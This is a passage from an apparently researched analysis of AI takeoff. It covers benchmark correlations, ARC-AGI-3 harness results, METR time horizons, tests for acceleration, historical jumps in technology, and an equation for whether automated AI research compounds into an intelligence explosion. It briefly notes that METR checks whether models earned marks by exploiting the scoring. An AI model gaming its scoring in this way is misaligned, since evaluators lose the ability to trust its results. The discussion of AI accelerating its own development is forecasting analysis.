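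The equal steps on the scale also come from the formula. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions. The objection seems right, though it weakens claims about how fast ability is growing more than it weakens claims about which model is ahead.

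### Bigger budgets raise everything

Language models could improve at everything without any one ability causing the rest, because later models usually get more computing power, more data and more attention from their developers. Similarly, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't increase vocabulary.

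Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, and benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well as those from the same field. (One part of its page gives 0.68 for different fields and 0.79 for the same field, and another part swaps the two figures.) It warns that release dates and training compute inflate such correlations. Its time-horizon data span models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the oldest and newest in the same order.

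Comparing models of similar age removes some of this effect. Krakauer grouped models by period and looked at four tests. Among the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. From September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived, it accounted for 64%. His title refers to this fall, but the last period contains only four models, and with four models the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated. He accepts that the result cannot be confirmed statistically. The correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge is more interesting. It was just 0.04, though that also rests on few models.

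Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all and developers can afford to. High correlations between benchmark scores are therefore hardly any evidence for one world over the other.

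After the common factor was removed, Epoch's second component gave higher scores to models that did well on benchmarks involving computer use or office tasks, and lower scores to those that did well at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding work that takes many steps, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a deep ability should have raised both. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data. They would seem to have little reason to buy practice material for each industry if skill transferred freely. However, the practice might also transfer very well, so the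 spending doesn't settle the question either.

Even if machine ability is a collection of skills, progress would not necessarily be slow. Developers could keep adding skills for as long as growth and investment paid for the work, though training a system in one skill would do little to improve its others.

### Games without instructions

To tell whether machine ability is general or a collection of skills, researchers would want to test models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for. This is difficult because, as Epoch AI notes, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called the ARC-AGI series, are the best-known attempt at such a test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently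 as a human can.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these as measures of passive fluid intelligence, because the solver gets all the information at the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, and a player's score depends on how many actions they use compared with a human baseline.

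Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading AI system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% without a custom adapter and 99.9% with one.

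The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it each new observation, sending its actions back and deciding what it can still see of earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the record instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting:

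| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run.

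OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stands to gain from this explanation, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support it.

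### What the two scores measure

The right number for comparing Astra with other companies' models is 62.7%, because it comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every model. Many people instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses and greatly exaggerates the improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this.

The 99.9% score is probably the better guide to what Astra can learn. The adapter contains no information about the games. It stores reasoning that the model has already produced, much as an ordinary memory would. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few written notes, would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at learning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar features. The comparison is rough, since Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's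 from a partly private set, but the gap is too large for memory alone to explain.

ARC Prize partly disagrees. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. This is a reasonable requirement for a general system, though it tests note-taking as well as learning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run programs. Astra wrote a navigation program for the maze game, then added code for combat and patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of model and tools. That combined performance matters more for takeoff than the model's performance alone, since a laboratory that wants research done will give its models memory and every tool it can.

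Astra also learned the games efficiently by one measure, the number of actions it used on each level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, but their lead lasted about six months.

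Counting actions captures only part of what Chollet's definition requires, because it measures experience within the game and leaves out whatever the model gained from training. Keeping some games private stops a developer from training on those particular games, but not on thousands of similar ones. The games are also much tidier than most work, with fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The result seems to be good evidence that models can now learn unfamiliar rules quickly within a familiar type of problem, but how far they can move from one type of problem to another is much less clear.

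### Gaps and strange intelligence

The third test of generality compares a system with the whole range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, October 2025) proposed a quantitative standard based on ten abilities. In Krakauer's summary, an AGI would match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The standard draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

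This differs from ARC Prize's definition, because a system could learn new games faster than anyone and still lack abilities that nearly every adult has. A profile of separate abilities can reveal such a gap, which a single index may hide. Averaging the profile into one percentage also hides it. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90%, but it would be unfit for most jobs if the tenth was remembering last week's work.

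Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that there is no correct way to sort and weight the many possible goals and environments. Suppose one system scores 90 at verbal puzzles and 30 at making sense of a cluttered room, while another scores 60 and 70. The second has the higher average, 65 to 60, if both skills are weighted equally, but the first leads by 75 to 62.5 if puzzles count three times as much.

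Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same area. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a good classifier give an absurd label by altering a picture in ways people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, in answer to critics who take such errors to mean that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. So a bizarre mistake is no better a guide to a machine's overall ability than an IQ score.

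Their warning about single tests seems correct, but a defender of a common scale has several replies. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher under any weighting, so the choice of weights matters less as the stronger system falls behind on fewer tasks. A particular question can also guide that choice. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value because he wants to know about economic effects. Finally, abilities correlate strongly across language models, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly.

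That last reply works only for comparisons between models. Models built in similar ways may fall roughly along one line while people lie well off it, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models. The ECI could then rank models quite well and still be useless for judging when one reaches "human level".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as AI's design differs from ours. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason to be cautious about naming those advantages. But new models don't always improve at everything. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, the blogger thezvi judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's opinion, but it fits an uneven profile of abilities better than a single ability that raises all the rest.

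### How much generality an explosion needs

An intelligence explosion is software-driven if it comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. To cause one, AI would have to do the work of an AI laboratory, but not unrelated work such as repairing roofs or drafting wills. Narrow strength in AI research could therefore be enough, and even many weaknesses at unrelated tasks would be little reassurance.

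If machine ability is a collection of skills, developers might well automate their own research first, because they understand the work, can check many results quickly by running a program, and can use each success to help build the next model. The research systems could then take over adding other skills, so that abilities which had each taken people years to develop might follow one another quickly. If machine ability is general, skill at AI research would arrive along with skill at nearly everything else. Law firms and hospitals would see large improvements at about the same time as the AI laboratories, and people outside the industry would have a better chance of noticing before an intelligence explosion was well under way.

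Calling skill at AI research "narrow" can be misleading, because the work combines different kinds of tasks. Researchers have to choose which experiments deserve scarce computing power, notice when a result is suspiciously good, and judge whether an idea that works on a small model will work on a large one. If AI systems still need people for one of these tasks, that gap could delay an intelligence explosion for years, while an equally large gap in recognising emotions, for example, might not delay it at all.

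It therefore makes sense to measure ability at AI research separately. OpenAI already rates its models on "AI self-improvement", their capacity to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is its first public model to get a "high" rating, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A company's rating of its own product is limited evidence, and a high rating doesn't mean that the model can do the whole job of AI research. But a general index would be a poor substitute, since Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

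## Whether AI capability is growing steadily, accelerating or jumping

Yudkowsky wanted each side of the takeoff debate to draw its growth curves and say which past observations would rule them out. Researchers now have enough data on language models to try this. If each improvement makes the next one easier, progress should speed up before takeoff. If AI lacks only one or two big insights, ability might jump with little warning. If AI improves along with the wider economy, as in Vinding's Model 2, its progress should stay close to the past trend.

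### Four shapes and two scales

Growth is constant if ability rises by the same amount each year, and it accelerates if the yearly rise gets bigger. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of acceleration that reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Yudkowsky's naive calculation about computer speed. A discontinuity is a sudden jump far above the earlier trend. Here is each shape over five years, in invented units:

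| Shape | Yearly values | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | Every year adds 2 |
| Acceleration | 10, 12, 16, 22, 30 | The yearly gain rises from 2 to 8 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | The next value is infinite |
| Discontinuity | 10, 12, 14, 34, 36 | One year brings ten years' progress |

Each hyperbolic value is 60 divided by the number of years left, which falls from five to one. Over the following year the number of years left falls to zero, and the value grows without limit. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth only until something stops it.

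The shape also depends on the scale. Suppose that the longest task a model can complete, its time horizon, goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours in successive years. Measured in hours, growth is accelerating, because the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the same series runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line. "Steady" and "accelerating" are therefore both correct descriptions of this growth. Researchers usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so when they say that progress has accelerated, they mean that the doubling time has become shorter.

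### How METR measures time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

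1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can mark.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates.
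3. It runs the model six times on each task, with tools, and checks whether the model got any of its marks by exploiting the scoring.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It finds the task length at which that curve passes through 50%.

The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be only 24 minutes.

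A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human testers to new hires because they had never seen the projects before. An employee who knows the code might finish the same task much sooner.

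### From two seconds to a working week

These are some of the highest values at different times:

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best model of the time | 2 seconds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Best model of the time | About 17 hours |
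| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in January and November 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March. After the January change, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. The November figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

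The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. For models since 2023, Globaia, which publishes charts of AI data, gives a doubling time of 129 days, or sevenfold growth a year. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the latest update, or tenfold growth a year. The trend line has therefore become steeper on a logarithmic scale. METR also compared curves fitted to the horizons, in hours, of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

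In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some longer ones that it mostly can't. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

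The formula above shows how large the error can be. If β is 0.6 and a model completes 60% of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 26 hours. If the model completes 70%, the curve crosses 50% at about 43 hours. With ten 16-hour tasks, one extra success would add about 17 hours to the horizon, and there would be no 43-hour tasks to check the new estimate against.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring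 philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at such work, but results from a single date can't show how quickly they are improving.

Performance in actual jobs gives another reason for caution. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the success rate down. But models do seem to perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead the ECI, and none met its standard for an employee.

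METR largely agrees that the length of the time horizon depends on the kind of task. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, though the horizons differed widely. The growth rate may therefore apply to other kinds of work even if the number of hours does not.

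### The trend in the capabilities index

Epoch AI gives these ECI values for some of the models that led the field:

| Date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (by definition) |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 (by definition) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

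Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then, the best reasoning models have improved at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

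Globaia gives a newer, higher score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. At 14 points a year, the top score would have reached only about 168 or 169 by then, so the model was nearly five months ahead of the trend. Some of the apparent jump could come from recalculation, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models. Globaia's November chart also puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126.

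### Epoch's test of eight curves

People easily see bends in a graph that are really noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for acceleration by asking which curves best predicted later models. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several benchmarks
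- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line that may break once, wherever the data suggest |
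| Log-augmented linear | Yearly gains that grow, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Yearly gains that grow by a constant amount |
| Power law | Gains that grow as a power of time |
| Exponential | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite ability at a finite date |

Epoch had already taken the logarithm of METR's hours, so a straight line on that metric means that the hours double at regular intervals. The exponential curve means that the number of doublings grows exponentially.

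A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. It scored each curve by the root-mean-square error of its predictions, having decided beforehand to rely mainly on those for the following six months.

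Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. One version included only record-setting models, another included only the main numbered releases, and the other two tracked the best score day by day. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch also tested whether leaving out single models, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve fit best.

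Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Using separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best across them. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. But several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the test couldn't determine how fast progress was accelerating.

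WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) at coding under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so acceleration in other kinds of work may have been smaller.

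Two straight lines fit well, which suggests that progress sped up in 2024 and then held its new pace. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the second line should bend upwards. The straight fit is only weak evidence against such a bend, because a gentle curve looks straight over a year and a half. Epoch also had the advantage of designing the reasoning split after the arrival date of reasoning models was known. It warns that the label "reasoning" covers several changes from the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

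### A second change of pace

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* presented evidence of another acceleration. Scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the new pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

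In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. But according to Globaia, adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR thinks this lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and catching up. It could also be too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks.

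Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reasons METR gives why its figure might be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This evidence makes a second acceleration at Anthropic seem likely, but the case for one across the whole industry is much weaker.

One fast year also can't show what the next will look like. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Globaia uses a model by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, to compare two possibilities. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old one, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the model gives four to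 five years' worth.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, looked through the history of technology for jumps. It measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of chess programs, which had a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The researchers have to use judgement in extending the earlier trend.

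Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported on 37 trends. She and her colleagues found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once and five more that clearly produced between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 events in all with smaller or less certain jumps. AI Impacts also found that 17 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 13 of those had one of more than a century.

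The first transatlantic telegraph cable is one of the most dramatic cases of a sudden jump in technology. AI Impacts calculates that in 1858 it improved the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Ships had been getting faster very slowly, and a slow earlier trend can make a jump look enormous when it is measured in years of progress.

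These counts show that large jumps happen, so smooth growth in the past does not guarantee smooth growth in the future. The cable used a completely different method from ships, and a new way of building AI might also cause a jump. The counts do not give the odds of a jump in AI, because AI Impacts (2015) did not pick its trends at random.

### Hanson on lumpiness

Hanson expects AI to progress mostly by small steps. Bergal (2019), introducing an interview with him, explains that he calls progress "lumpy" if it depends on a few big improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most of the value in tools comes from specific ones, and that intelligence likewise consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He also compares AI to biological organisms and industrial economies, which improve through many small changes.

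The question matters for takeoff because a team that found one very large improvement might get far ahead of everyone else. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research advances in unusually large lumps. If it does, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He noted that one statistical model describes citation patterns well for all but a tiny fraction of papers, and he expected recent machine learning to be not much lumpier than most fields in history.

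A good objection on Issa Rice's wiki is that citations in ordinary fields already follow a power law, in which a few papers receive a very large share. If that counts as lumpy, a normal amount of lumpiness might be enough for one team to get far ahead. Citations also measure the attention a paper gets, which can differ from how much it improves a model.

The ECI gives more direct evidence, and most of it favours Hanson. Between March 2025 and June 2026, eleven models set new records, none by more than 3.2 points, which is under three months' progress at the recent rate. Frequent releases help to keep the steps small, since a company that waited two years between models would show bigger jumps from the same research.

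### Whether reasoning models were a jump

The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest candidate for a recent jump in AI capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI in June 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, which would have put the top score at about 131.4 in September. Instead, o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, a little under a year ahead of the trend. By December, o1 was nearly 10 points above the trend, or about 19 months ahead.

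Reasoning models brought a modest jump followed by faster growth, which was not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. From June to December 2024 the top score rose by 12.7 points, which would have taken about 25 months at the old rate. But ten years may be too high a threshold for assessing AI risk, because some takeoff models predict that the whole transition would take less than a year. A regulator or a rival company would be very surprised by 25 months' worth of progress in six months, even though it falls well short of the ten-year threshold.

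A single benchmark can make a jump look larger than it is, because percentage scores barely move while a test is far too hard for models, then climb quickly once models get near its level. The best reported scores on ARC-AGI-3 without the custom adapter rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. The first gain was about 7 percentage points and the second about 55. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose about 17-fold and then about 20-fold, so the two gains look much more similar, although the second took only about half as long.

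A count of the tasks at which AI beats people can also make gradual progress look like a jump. If a hundred tasks all require nearly the same level of planning, AI that slowly improves at planning will beat people at none of them for years and then at most of them within months.

### Growth without feedback

AI progress can speed up without AI contributing to its own development. Suppose capability rises one step each time compute grows tenfold. If more money lets developers achieve each tenfold increase in one year instead of two, capability will rise twice as fast.

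Developers have also spent more. Globaia reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps developers build better models and earn more revenue. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customers and chip factories, and it would work even if people wrote all the code.

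Steady growth in compute can explain why a line is steep, but not why it became steeper in 2024. A change in how developers used compute might explain that. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. For example, if that share rose from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning compute would grow 50-fold on top of any growth in the total. After that, the share could at most double. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction still has a year to run.

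Faster growth in training compute does not seem to explain the recent change at Anthropic, since METR says it is confident of ruling that out. More generally, the shape of a curve can't show whether a change came from AI's own contribution, better ideas by people or a one-off change in training. AI could also be contributing to its own progress while the curve stays straight. If AI help doubled the amount of research just as each further improvement became twice as hard to find, progress would continue at its old pace. The curve would look the same as if AI had contributed nothing, but progress would slow as soon as the help was withdrawn.

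## Whether research on AI software has increasing or diminishing returns

Whether AI's help makes progress accelerate depends on whether the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists who study innovation have an equation relating the two. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research on AI software. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Tom Davidson, who published a takeoff model in 2023.

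### The equation

Software efficiency, written A, measures how little compute developers need to reach a given level of AI performance. If A doubles, half the compute gives the same result. Research effort, written E, is the effective number of researchers. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

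growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The top of the fraction is the research people put in, and λ determines how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because many duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The bottom is the difficulty of the next improvement, and β determines how fast that difficulty grows as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard.

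As long as people do the research, research effort E depends on hiring and not on software efficiency A. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and each doubling of effort then produces r = λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio r is called the returns to research effort.

Full automation changes what E depends on. Suppose AI systems do every research task and the stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting E = kA into the equation, where k is a constant, gives

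growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the power of A is positive and growth gets faster as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The dividing line is λ = β, or r = 1.

"Diminishing returns" can therefore mean that ideas get harder to find, which happens whenever β is above zero and which nearly everyone in this debate accepts. It can also mean that returns diminish by enough to stop an acceleration, which depends on r.

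Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses r for 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. His r is the power of A in dA/dt under full automation. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they can be far apart elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, λ/β is 3 and Ord's r is 1.4.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

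They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

From then on, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the series went on forever, the total would be only about 19 months, by which time efficiency would be infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

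The 17-month estimate is quite sensitive to its inputs. If the first doubling took eight months, it would be about two and a half years. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because duplicated effort should push λ below 1, but 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace 2.6-fold. Data from a period of steady growth can fix only the ratio of λ to β, so the separate values are much less certain than r. The value of r indicates whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months.

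The example is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, whereas full automation would probably bring a large one-off increase in research effort on the first day.

### Millions of automated researchers

To estimate the size of that increase, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a company's models can produce in a day by the number needed for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. Allowing for the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million.

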